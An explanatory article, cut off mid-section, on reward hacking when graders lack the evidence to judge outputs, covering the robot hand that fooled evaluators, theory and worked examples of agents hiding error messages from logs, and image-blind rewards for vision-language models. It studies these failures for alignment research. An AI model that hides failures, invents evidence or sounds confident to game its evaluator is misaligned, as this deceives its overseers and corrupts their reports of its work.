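# Reward models that cannot perceive what they are grading

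## What a reward model is shown and what it is not

A reward model is a program that scores another AI model's outputs during training. Developers use one when they cannot write a formula for what they want, such as a helpful answer or a graceful backflip. Training shifts the AI model towards outputs that score well. This works only if the reward model is given the facts that decide whether an output is good, and in practice it often isn't. It may score a description of a photograph without the photograph, or an account of a web search without the search results. It then scores wrong outputs that look right as highly as correct ones.

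In an early case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human judgements. Evaluators watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to the goal. In one task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so it looked to the evaluators as if it was grasping the object when it was holding nothing.

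OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This changed the image rather than how carefully people judged it, which suggests that the fault lay in what they could see. The case is thin evidence because the announcement has no figures on how often the behaviour appeared, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method at length without mentioning the hand. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) later described the agent as learning "to fool the human evaluator", which suggests more cunning than the case needs, since hovering in front of the object won approval and training reinforces whatever wins approval.

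### How scores turn into behaviour

The policy is the model being trained. The grader is whatever scores the policy's outputs, and it can be a person, a fixed rule, a prompted language model, or a trained reward model. The evidence is whatever determines whether an output is right, such as the image, the tool result, the cited page, or the actual position of the hand.

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an output, the grader returns a number, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The number is the policy's only information about quality, so if a real grasp and a fake one get the same number, nothing in the process favours the real one.

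People are too slow to supply all those numbers. For the backflip, the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience while the human evaluator put in less than one. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict what the human would have preferred, and let the policy practise against the predictions. A rater sees two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chooses one, declares a tie or clicks "can't tell". The reward model assigns a number to every moment of a clip, and the sum over the clip, R, has to account for the choice:

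$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If two clips have equal sums, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A clip whose sum is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose sum is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the odds of a win. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The policy keeps training on the predicted reward while raters compare new clips of its behaviour. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks.

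The formula includes the raters' choices but nothing about what actually happened in the simulator. Giving the reward model more input data does not by itself fix this. In the robotics tasks, the reward model received the agent's observations and actions while the raters saw only video, but it was still learning to reproduce the raters' judgments. If those judgments are wrong in a consistent way, a reward model that fits them well will be wrong in the same way.

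Christiano and colleagues were aware of some of this. They dropped the standard penalty on large torques (the turning forces at the joints) from their robotics tasks because a human supervisor cannot see torques directly. They told raters to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and warned that a pendulum would often swing off the side of the screen, in which case "can't tell" was a proper answer. They excluded pairs marked that way from the training data. But the "can't tell" option helps only when the rater notices that something is missing. That is easy when a pendulum leaves the frame, but when a hand blocks the view of an object, the picture still looks complete.

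Gaining reward without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking, or specification gaming. Much of it has nothing to do with missing evidence. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down. The reward rule measured the height correctly, but that height was the wrong thing to measure. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), which comes from the same project as the robot hand, reports an agent that played Pong by batting the ball back and forth endlessly, without trying to win the point. Human feedback had stopped early in training, so the reward model had to estimate rewards for situations no rater had judged. Its estimates were too high, even though nothing blocked anyone's view of the game.

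### Four ways to lack the evidence

An uninformed grader is one that does not get the evidence it needs to judge the output. The evidence can be lost at four points.

- A whole modality, such as images, never reaches the grader. One reward that Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, built for questions about pictures has access to a risk label "but neither the reference solution nor the image".
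- Tool results are absent from the transcript the grader reads. People rate ChatGPT's answers with a thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages behind them, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out.
- The state of the environment lies outside the grader's view. In a worked example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installing software suppresses the error messages, and the evaluator reads only the log.
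- The grader receives the evidence but cannot read it well. A judge may have the whole chart in front of it and still misread the one short bar that the question is about.

The reward from Yao and colleagues shows that the first gap can make a score completely independent of what a picture contains. The reward is a rule that looks for refusal phrases in the answer. When the label marks a picture as ambiguous, a refusal earns 2.0 points and an answer earns 0.5, before small adjustments for things like length. The researchers deliberately built the rule this way to study its effects in training, so it is not evidence of how common such rewards are.

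How much a grader needs to see tool results depends on what it has to judge. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) prints the prompts for two judges used in training, both running on the small model GPT-5 Nano. One decides whether a tool call was necessary. Its template has slots for the tool and its input, but not for its output. That may be enough to judge necessity, but it would be useless for judging whether the policy reported the output truthfully. The other judge compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer, a known correct answer supplied to the grader, and is told to ignore the reasoning and intermediate steps. A reference answer can replace much of the missing evidence. For example, the judge can tell that 1947 does not match 1952 without seeing the search results. But the reference covers only the final answer, so the judge doesn't penalize an invented story about how the policy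 got there.

Missing tool results and missing environment state need different fixes, though they are easy to confuse. Tool results are already in the trajectory, the full record of an agent's run, so the fix is to stop removing them. But a grader can see the entire record and still not know the state of the system. If the agent discarded its error messages, the log won't contain them, and someone has to check whether the software runs. Lang and colleagues, who also formally analyze evaluation from partial observations, count the robot hand as a precursor to the problem they study.

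Poor reading is the hardest of the four to recognise from outside. One natural test is to edit the image so that the correct verdict flips, leave the text alone, and see whether the judge's verdict flips too. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows that a judge can fail this test either because it ignores the image or because it looks but can't make out the detail that changed. A policy in training gets much the same signal in both cases, since the score does not change with the image. The difference matters to the developer because a judge that ignores images may need a different procedure, while one that cannot resolve them needs better visual perception or a larger image. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges of text and images, Khanbayov and Kurban cite scores of 75 to 80% for the strongest model and over 90% for humans.

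### Having the evidence and judging badly

A grader can also have all the evidence it needs and still get the answer wrong. A familiar example is length bias, the tendency to prefer the longer of two answers. If a grader reads two complete essays and picks the worse one because it is longer, more evidence won't help, because the fault is in how the grader weighs what it already has. A rough way to distinguish this problem from missing evidence is to supply the evidence, keep the standards the same, and see whether the verdicts improve. Adding the white lines to the robot-hand scene did improve them.

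In practice the two often occur together. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, as judges. One example pairs a photograph of a park bench with the question of what the park is called. One answer says that the photograph does not show the name. The other gives a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on the bench. Human annotators preferred the first answer, but the model preferred the second, even though it was given the photograph. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly replied that the name could not be determined from the image.

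The judge had the evidence and could read it, but still preferred the more informative answer. This looks like bad judgement rather than missing evidence, but the aggregate results make the distinction less clear. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of human preferences, GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 66.45% of the time with the image and 65.46% without it, so for most purposes it was judging the text. Zou and colleagues also found that the preference for informative answers grew stronger when they removed the image. Without the image, nothing contradicts a confident detail, so the detail counts for more. Length explains only part of the preference. GPT-4o was 59.0 percentage points less accurate when the more informative answer was the wrong one, and making the answers equally long only narrowed the gap to 44.6 points.

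GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges seem to rely more on the image. Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on image editing, using a scale where a judge that ignores the image scores 0 and one whose verdict always follows it scores 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.43, and Gemini-3.5-Flash, the most recent of the nine, averaged 0.70. Their caution about low scores applies to both numbers, so some of the improvement may come from perceiving the image better rather than relying on it more.

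### A question about a bar chart

A policy that receives images during training may not be learning from them. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write that "an image in the prompt is not an image in the learning signal". They trained vision-language models with no visual information, then tested them with the images restored. Models with 3 billion parameters still made roughly half the gain of models trained on real images, and those with 7 billion made nearly four fifths of it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists guessing from language and bypassing vision as a primary pattern of reward hacking in vision-language models.

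Charts make the problem easy to see because a chart question usually has one right answer and many plausible wrong ones. Yao and colleagues illustrate their work with a policy that answers a chart question correctly, makes up the visual evidence for its answer, and receives a high reward. In a simpler example, the grader doesn't even have a reference answer. The policy receives a bar chart of monthly sales, on which the bar for March reaches 40 units, and the question "How many units were sold in March?" The grader receives the question and the text of the policy's answer, but not the chart.

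The policy might output "The March bar is at 40 units," the same sentence with 60 in place of 40, or a statement that it cannot read the March bar. The grader can distinguish the third reply from the first two because it doesn't answer the question, but a grader that cannot see the chart has no basis for choosing between 40 and 60.

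## How training exploits evidence the grader lacks

Because the grader in the bar-chart example cannot tell 40 from 60, training gives the policy no reward for looking at the chart. A grader without the image I computes a reward r(q, y) that depends only on the question q and the answer y. For any policy that uses the image, there is a second policy that ignores the chart it is given, picks another at random from the charts that come with the same question, and gives the answer the first policy would have given for that one. Both policies produce the same mix of answers to every question, so they earn the same average reward.

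A blind policy can earn the maximum possible reward, whatever the chart contains, by always giving the highest-scoring answer to each question. This argument doesn't hold if the grader has a reference answer, since that changes with the chart.

### What the penalty for drifting preserves

Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, although Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, treat it as optional in their account of the standard set-up. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a given chart and question, training then aims to maximise

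$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(q,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid I,q) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid I,q)\big)$$

where π is the policy and π_ref is the starting model. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid I,q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,q)\; e^{r(q,y)/\beta}}{Z(I,q)}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute π* back in. The objective becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. A KL divergence is never below zero, so nothing beats π = π*.

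The chart now influences the policy only through the starting model, since the reward factor is the same for every chart. With a large β, that factor stays close to 1, and the policy uses the chart about as much as before. As β shrinks, differences in score matter more and eventually outweigh whatever the starting model took from the chart.

Suppose, for illustration, that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −1, and an admission that the chart is unreadable 0. The grader cannot see the chart, so it relies on tone and scores confident answers as if they were usually right.

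| Answer | Chance of being right, as the grader estimates it | Grader's score | Real chance of being right | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident guess | 95% | 0.9 | 20% | −0.6 |
| Careful, hedged reading | 80% | 0.6 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Admission that it cannot make out the chart | none | 0 | none | 0 |

Suppose that on a legible chart the starting model guesses 10% of the time, reads carefully 80% of the time and gives up 10% of the time. The formula then gives these results:

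| | Guess | Careful reading | Admission | Grader's average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| β = 0.3 | 25% | 74% | 1% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| β = 0.1 | 72% | 28% | under 0.1% | 0.81 | −0.20 |
| β = 0.05 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% | 0.89 | −0.57 |

The score climbs steadily while the answers get worse. Blurred charts show the model's loss of image use more directly. Suppose that when a chart is blurred, the starting model sensibly says it can't read the chart 80% of the time, guesses 10% of the time, and reads carefully the other 10%. After training at β = 0.1, the model guesses on 95% of blurred charts and says it can't read the chart less than 0.1% of the time, whether or not the chart is blurred.

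The one exception to the fading is an exact tie. If "40 units" and "60 units" get the same score, the reward factor cancels, and the odds between them stay where the starting model put them at any β. A model that favoured the correct 40 by four to one would still do so after training. But if the grader scores "60 units" higher by just 0.1, for any reason, then at β = 0.05 the odds shift towards it by a factor of about 7.4, and the wrong answer becomes nearly twice as likely as the right one.

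Real training stops short of this optimum, and changing a model's answers about one chart also changes its answers about others. The percentages therefore show the direction of the change but don't predict actual results.

### Training on what the evaluator believes

Without the chart, the grader in the table relies on an assumption about confident answers. Such assumptions are central to Lang and colleagues' theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods used to train the backflip.

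Let s be the full history of one run and G(s) its true return, the total reward collected during the run. J(π) is the average of G over the runs that policy π produces, so a good policy has a high J. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and quite different runs can produce the same log. The evaluator therefore relies on a belief B(s′ | o), the probability it assigns to history s′ given observation o.

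When comparing two observations, the evaluator estimates the average return behind each of them under B, and then chooses by the same formula that turned a difference in reward into the odds of preferring a clip. The training system treats these choices as judgements of the runs themselves. What it learns is therefore

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

which measures how good a run looks. J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over the policy's runs. Lang and colleagues show that if a given history always produces the same observation, and comparisons are unlimited, RLHF selects the policies that maximise J_obs. In the chart example, the confident guess has a G_obs of 0.9 and an average G of −0.6.

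The evaluator can err in two directions. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. Its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or again zero. Lang and colleagues average both errors over a policy's runs and define two kinds of failure by comparison with a reference policy, normally the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy, and a higher J_obs.
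- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy, and a lower J.

The second failure is less obvious because a lower underestimation error means the evaluator is better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student's weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor. The student could cover last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work gives the advisor a more accurate picture but leaves no time to plan. Both definitions are inequalities between averages, so behavior can be "deceptive" in this sense without any intent to deceive.

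Their central theorem concerns what happens when RLHF goes wrong. Suppose that observations are deterministic, that the policy RLHF selects is not truly optimal, and that the truly optimal policy does not maximise J_obs. Then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the optimal one. The proof is short. For any single run, overestimation error minus underestimation error equals G_obs minus G. Averaging over runs gives

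$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The selected policy looks at least as good as the optimal one but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. This can happen only if the selected policy has more overestimation or less underestimation than the optimal one.

The theorem only sorts failures into kinds after they have occurred, and doesn't show how often they occur or how large they are. It also assumes perfect optimisation and an evaluator who computes expected returns, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge real people do not do. They extend the result to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

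### Hidden errors and verbose logs

Lang and colleagues work out in full the case of the agent that suppresses its error messages, along with a second small example.

In the first, the agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The drivers are worth 1, and a working CUDA installation adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r, because the user dislikes concealment. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try CUDA with normal logging, or try it with errors hidden.

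If the agent stops, the log says nothing about CUDA. If it hides a failure, the log says nothing about CUDA either. Let p_H be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure on seeing such a log. The silent log then looks worth 1 − p_H(5 + r), while a visible failure is plainly worth −4. Hiding a failure looks better whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With r = 1, the threshold is about 83%. An evaluator who is 80% sure that silence means a concealed failure still rewards concealment, because a visible failure is certain to look bad.

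Suppose a CUDA installation works half the time, the evaluator's p_H is 50%, and r = 1. Attempting the installation with normal logging has an average return of 3.5, which is also how it appears to the evaluator. Attempting it with errors hidden has a true average return of only 3 but appears to have 4.5, so RLHF selects it. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5.

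A more suspicious evaluator fixes this case but causes a failure in another. If the installation works less than a third of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. Suppose it works 10% of the time and p_H is 90%. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator values the silent log at −4.4. Trying CUDA with the errors visible is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects the visible attempt, which is overjustification because the agent tries an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding a failure. When success is this unlikely but still possible, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy.

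In the second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no trace and looks the same as skipping it. A verbose option prints proof of success, at a cost r for the clutter. Success is worth 5 and failure costs 1. Let p be the chance of success and p_D the probability that the evaluator gives to a silent success when the log does not mention NumPy. The threshold is

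$$p_D = \frac{p(6-r)-1}{5}$$

If the grader's trust is above a threshold, the agent skips installing NumPy and still gets credit for it; otherwise, it uses the verbose option. With p at 50% and r = 1, the threshold is 30%, so quite modest trust is enough for the agent to earn more reward by doing nothing.

The correct choice here is the ordinary quiet installation, but RLHF never selects it. To the evaluator, a successful quiet installation looks the same as skipping the installation, while a failed one leaves an error in the log. Skipping therefore looks better on average. The evaluator's level of trust affects only which wrong policy RLHF selects.

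Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by simulation. They fitted a reward to the choice probabilities of a synthetic evaluator, computed the best policy for it, and varied r and the evaluator's belief, with success chances of 50%. In the CUDA example, the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it matched except in four settings, where the agent used verbose logging although the theory predicted it would skip the installation. The simulation had only seven states and known probabilities, so it confirms the algebra but is not evidence about language models.

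Lang and colleagues give a counterexample showing that the evaluator cannot always correct for this by choosing differently. Two outcomes look identical to the evaluator, but pursuing the better one carries a small risk of ending in a third outcome that looks different. If the evaluator favours the shared appearance, training selects the worse of the two lookalikes because it carries no risk. Otherwise training selects the third outcome, so no rule for choosing between observations leads to the right action.

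Overestimation also does not measure harm. In another set of small examples, Lang and colleagues find that a policy that looks better than it is can be a bad choice or the best one available, and that policies that look worse than they are can also be good or bad choices.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

The gap between J_obs and J disappears if the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the run, knows how the environment works, and updates its beliefs perfectly. The evaluator still overrates some runs and underrates others, but these errors cancel on average. This holds even if the evaluator observes nothing, because it can calculate the policy's average return from what it already knows.

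In the chart example, an evaluator who knew that this policy's confident guesses are right one time in five would score them at −0.6 without seeing any charts. That would be enough to stop training from favouring the confident tone. But the evaluator still could not tell whether 40 or 60 was the correct answer for a particular chart, so the policy would still get no reward for reading that chart correctly.

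Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and the assumptions are especially hard to meet during training because the policy keeps changing. A belief about the policy that was once accurate may become wrong. If confident answers used to be right 95% of the time, a grader that learned this early on will keep rewarding confidence after training has taught the policy to sound confident even when it is wrong. Collecting fresh judgements helps only if the evaluators find out how accurate the new answers are, which requires someone to look at the charts.

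### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

Another remedy changes how the training system interprets the feedback, without changing the evaluator. If the system accounted for the evaluator taking a silent log as evidence of a successful installation, it could credit the approval to successful installations instead of silent logs.

Lang and colleagues work out how much this can recover when the system knows B exactly and has unlimited comparisons. Two return functions still produce identical feedback if their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under the evaluator's belief after every possible observation. Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of such differences that could arise from rewards on individual states. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant, which does not affect which policy is best.

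The NumPy example has no ambiguity, so a system that models the evaluator's belief can find the right policy. The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The feedback therefore determines only a weighted average of the values of those two successes. A return function that assigns an enormous value to success with error messages off, and a correspondingly low value to success with them on, fits the feedback perfectly. A policy trained on this function would hide errors, even though the system modelled the evaluator correctly.

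In the simulations, ordinary RLHF found the right policy in none of four settings, and the belief-aware version found it in three. The belief-aware version failed in the fourth, a CUDA setting, because of the ambiguity. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, another CUDA setting, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

Belief modelling can make things worse. In one example with three actions, two look alike and are equally good, while the third is visibly different and better. Ordinary RLHF chooses the third, but a belief-aware system may settle on a return function that fits the feedback and ranks one of the lookalikes first. When several return functions fit the feedback, the choice between them has to depend on something else.

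No one knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly, so the effect of small errors in modeling them matters. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportionally small error in the inferred return. However, the constant of proportionality depends on the beliefs and grows as they come closer to leaving an ambiguity. In a nearly ambiguous case, the assumed beliefs may have to be very accurate to keep the error in the inferred return small.

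The larger obstacle is that people do not hold probability distributions over every possible history of a computer system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these distributions with features, such as whether code is valid or contains a security hole. Each feature has a true strength in a given run, and the evaluator forms an impression of that strength from what they observe. The evaluator's score is the sum of these impressions, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about the feature.

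The chart example can show how this works. Suppose the system knows that the evaluator cares only about whether an answer is right, and that the evaluator thinks confident answers are right 95% of the time and hedged ones 80%. Let a be the value of a right answer and b the value of a wrong one. The two scores from the table give

$$0.95a + 0.05b = 0.9, \qquad 0.80a + 0.20b = 0.6$$

The only solution is a = 1 and b = −1, which are the evaluator's true values. Both of the evaluator's beliefs were badly wrong, but the system could still recover these values because it had an accurate model of those beliefs.

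Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The feedback determines the return whenever the true features of every possible run are weighted sums of the evaluator's impressions. They call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains. In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four blocks of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. The evaluator believes that no block has a vulnerability, so the scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a return function that rewards them fits as well as the true one. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices solves the problem, even though the evaluator still misses the first one.

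They also relax the need for an exact belief model. A substitute works if it can express every combination of values and feedback that the true model could produce, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building substitutes from large pretrained models, which would represent both what happened in a run and what the evaluator thinks happened. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments.

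With an uninformed grader, the two equations recover what a right answer is worth, but to reward an actual answer, the system must still determine whether it is right, which requires the chart. Lang and Forré avoid this problem by assuming that the true features of every run are known. Belief modelling therefore makes sense when the training system has evidence the human lacked, as when an agent's full record exists but is too long for anyone to read. Even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs can't supply evidence that nobody has.

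### Quality that the grader does not measure

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that the problem is much wider than missing evidence. They borrow a model from economics in which an employee neglects whatever the employer cannot measure. In their version, an output has N dimensions of quality, the evaluation covers only K of them, and the agent has limited effort to divide among all N.

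The agent weights each dimension partly by what the evaluation rewards and partly by what the developer really wants. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the share that comes from the evaluation. If w is a dimension's true importance and r its weight in the evaluation, the ratio of the agent's weight to the true one is

$$D = \begin{cases} \lambda\, r/w + (1-\lambda) & \text{if the evaluation covers the dimension} \\ 1-\lambda & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

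Wang and Huang call D the distortion index. It is always lowest for the dimensions that the evaluation doesn't cover. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into these dimensions than it ideally should, and normally puts in less.

In the bar chart example, suppose that sounding precise and matching the chart are equally important, but the grader measures only the first, at its proper weight. With λ at 0.8, matching the chart gets a fifth of the weight it deserves, and the effort spent on it can fall much further. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent should split its effort evenly, but it puts about 96% into sounding precise and only 4% into matching the chart. That 4% comes entirely from the agent having already partly absorbed the developer's aims, much as the starting model was the only source of image use in the earlier derivation.

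Wang and Huang also argue that agents with more tools will hack more. Each tool adds at least one thing to check, and so does each pair of tools that can interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 things to check and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who adds five checks for every tool covers 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. As the number of tools grows, coverage falls towards zero unless evaluation effort grows with the square of that number.

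The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion about hacking also requires distortion to grow as coverage shrinks. Wang and Huang attribute this to their earlier proposition, which shows only that some distortion exists. Counting dimensions also treats them as equally important, when many pairs of tools may hardly matter. And they concede that effort on a measured dimension can improve an unmeasured one, which reduces the effect. They propose a direct test, giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the quality of whatever the evaluation leaves out, but they have not run it. They also claim that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself, but they label this a conjecture.

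Their result also depends on the evaluation leaving something out. Giving the grader the chart adds the missing dimension, and their model then predicts more effort on matching the chart. "Inevitable" here means that some gap will remain, which doesn't rule out closing the most damaging ones.

### Wrong scores that do no harm

A grader without the evidence gives many wrong scores, but most of them may not matter. Policy-gradient training, the usual method for language models, favours answers that score above the policy's current average. Shang and colleagues asked which reward errors change the outcome of this training.

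They find two kinds of harmless error. The first is in scoring answers that fall below the policy's average. These answers generally lose probability anyway, so it makes little difference how far below the average the grader scores them. The second is in scoring answers that the policy almost never gives. A blind grader might give a high score to the claim that March sales reached nine million units, but if the starting model practically never makes that claim, training has nothing to amplify. This guarantee weakens quickly as training continues, because in the proof, the starting probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

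Some grading errors speed up training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1, and the starting model gives the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Training on the true values first shifts probability to the mediocre answer and then stalls. If the grader wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, training shifts probability directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long when the best answer starts rare enough. Their proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients.

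They also trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to compare two ways of rewarding answers that had to satisfy two constraints. When the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, giving half a point for each sometimes led it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success let it learn both. When it started out about equally good at both, either reward tended to work.

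If errors differ this much in their effects, a grader's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the improvement with the reward models' accuracy. Accuracy usually predicted improvement better when it was adjusted to ignore errors that are probably harmless, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. These experiments used a separate reward model as the ground truth, so its errors carry over into the results.

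The confident guess in the chart example is in the harmful category because the starting model already gives it 10% of the time, its score of 0.9 is well above the policy's average of 0.57, and it outscores the careful reading, which is better. Scoring an admission at 0 seems harmless on a legible chart, where an admission is worth less than a careful reading. But Shang and colleagues make an exception for cases where the answer that scores below average is the best one. If the chart is so blurred that a careful reading is right only four times in ten, the admission is the best answer available, and training with a grader that cannot see the blur teaches the model to stop giving it.

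## Text-only rewards for tasks about images

The grader in the bar-chart example has neither the chart nor a reference answer. In the usual way of training vision-language models, the grader still lacks the image but does have a reference answer. *HopChain* (2026) sets out the standard reward. The policy receives an image and a question and produces a response o, the dataset supplies the correct answer a, and

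$$R(o, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } o \text{ is equivalent to } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The image does not appear in the formula. All the grader's information about it is in a, which someone wrote down before training began.

*Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents an open recipe of this kind, with 600,000 training questions from 59 datasets and ten ways of scoring accuracy. Eight compare the policy's answer with a stored one, such as a number, an option letter, or the coordinates of a box around an object. Another uses a program to check whether the response follows instructions such as length limits and required keywords. For open-ended requests such as captions, a text-only language model, Qwen3-32B, scores the response from 1 to 10, with a reference answer if one exists. Accuracy makes up 80% of the reward, and following a set format makes up the other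 20%. None of the ten methods uses the image, yet five already post-trained models gained 2.9 to 5.4 points on average across 30 visual benchmarks.

Even comparing one text answer with another can be difficult. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report on two vision-language models, notes that "43" and "43.0" are the same answer in a maths problem but not in a transcription task. In pilot runs, after more than 500 training iterations, the policy answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some language-model judges accepted it. A judge given the right number can reject that answer without seeing the image, so the mistake came from poor judgement, not from being unable to see. In another run, a weak checker for questions about multiple images made the model collapse in every subject, including maths and science, which had their own well-tuned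 checker.

### Why developers leave the image out

Matching strings takes almost no compute, and a text-only judge needs less than one that processes images. Developers also distrust judges that use the images. *VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares answers purely in text to avoid "biases from visual content" and the weaknesses of vision-language models. Its judge gives only 0 or 1, to limit misjudgements. A text judge also makes it possible to reuse ordinary question-and-answer datasets whose answers are too varied for exact matching, and the team collected 130,000 such examples.

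Cost mattered even more for video. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V, a vision model from OpenAI, caption 900,000 videos using ten frames from each. ChatGPT then scored a video model's answers from 1 to 5 using the question, a reference answer and the caption. The researchers put the cost of scoring at under $20, whereas an earlier project spent $3,000 on 10,000 human judgements. The $20 can't include the captions, but developers can reuse them. Training on about 17,000 pairs of good and bad answers raised the model's average accuracy on three video benchmarks from 62.65% to 70.75%.

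The captions were an imperfect substitute for the videos. Zhang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores on 490 videos with scores from GPT-4V, which saw the video frames. The correlation was 0.47. Excluding ties, the two models agreed on which of two answers was better a little over 70% of the time, while chance would give 50%. GPT-4V had also written the captions, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that either model was right about the videos.

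### Training on refusals and keywords

The most detailed study of what image-blind rewards do in training is by Yao and colleagues. In their main task, the policy receives a picture with a request and has to answer if the request is benign and refuse if it is risky. They also included ambiguous requests, for which the reference response is an answer with a brief safety note. They took Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on reference responses, and then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

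- **R1** is the refusal-phrase rule described earlier. Refusing a risky request earns 3 points and answering it loses 3. Answering a benign request earns 1.5 and refusing it loses 1.5.
- **R2** gives fewer points for the decision and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as the reference response. If the response contains a fraction c of the reference's words, it earns 3√c.
- **R3** adds a check of visual evidence to R2. In the safety task, a rule compares the response with a list of things in the picture, about 19 per image, which another model had extracted beforehand. The response gains points for naming them and loses points for words found in neither the list nor the reference. In a second task, with questions about charts, a vision-language model looks at the chart and decides whether the response is grounded in it.

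The safety rewards also subtract 0.01 points per word. Only the chart version of R3 gives the image to a grader during training.

A better-informed judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, then evaluated the results with access to the image, the request, the risk label and the reference. The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained policy's responses that this judge labels as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share, counted only where the training reward prefers the new response to the one from the fine-tuned starting model:

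$$\text{NRFR} = \Pr\big[\,y_{\text{RL}} \text{ is hacking} \;\big|\; r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\,\big]$$

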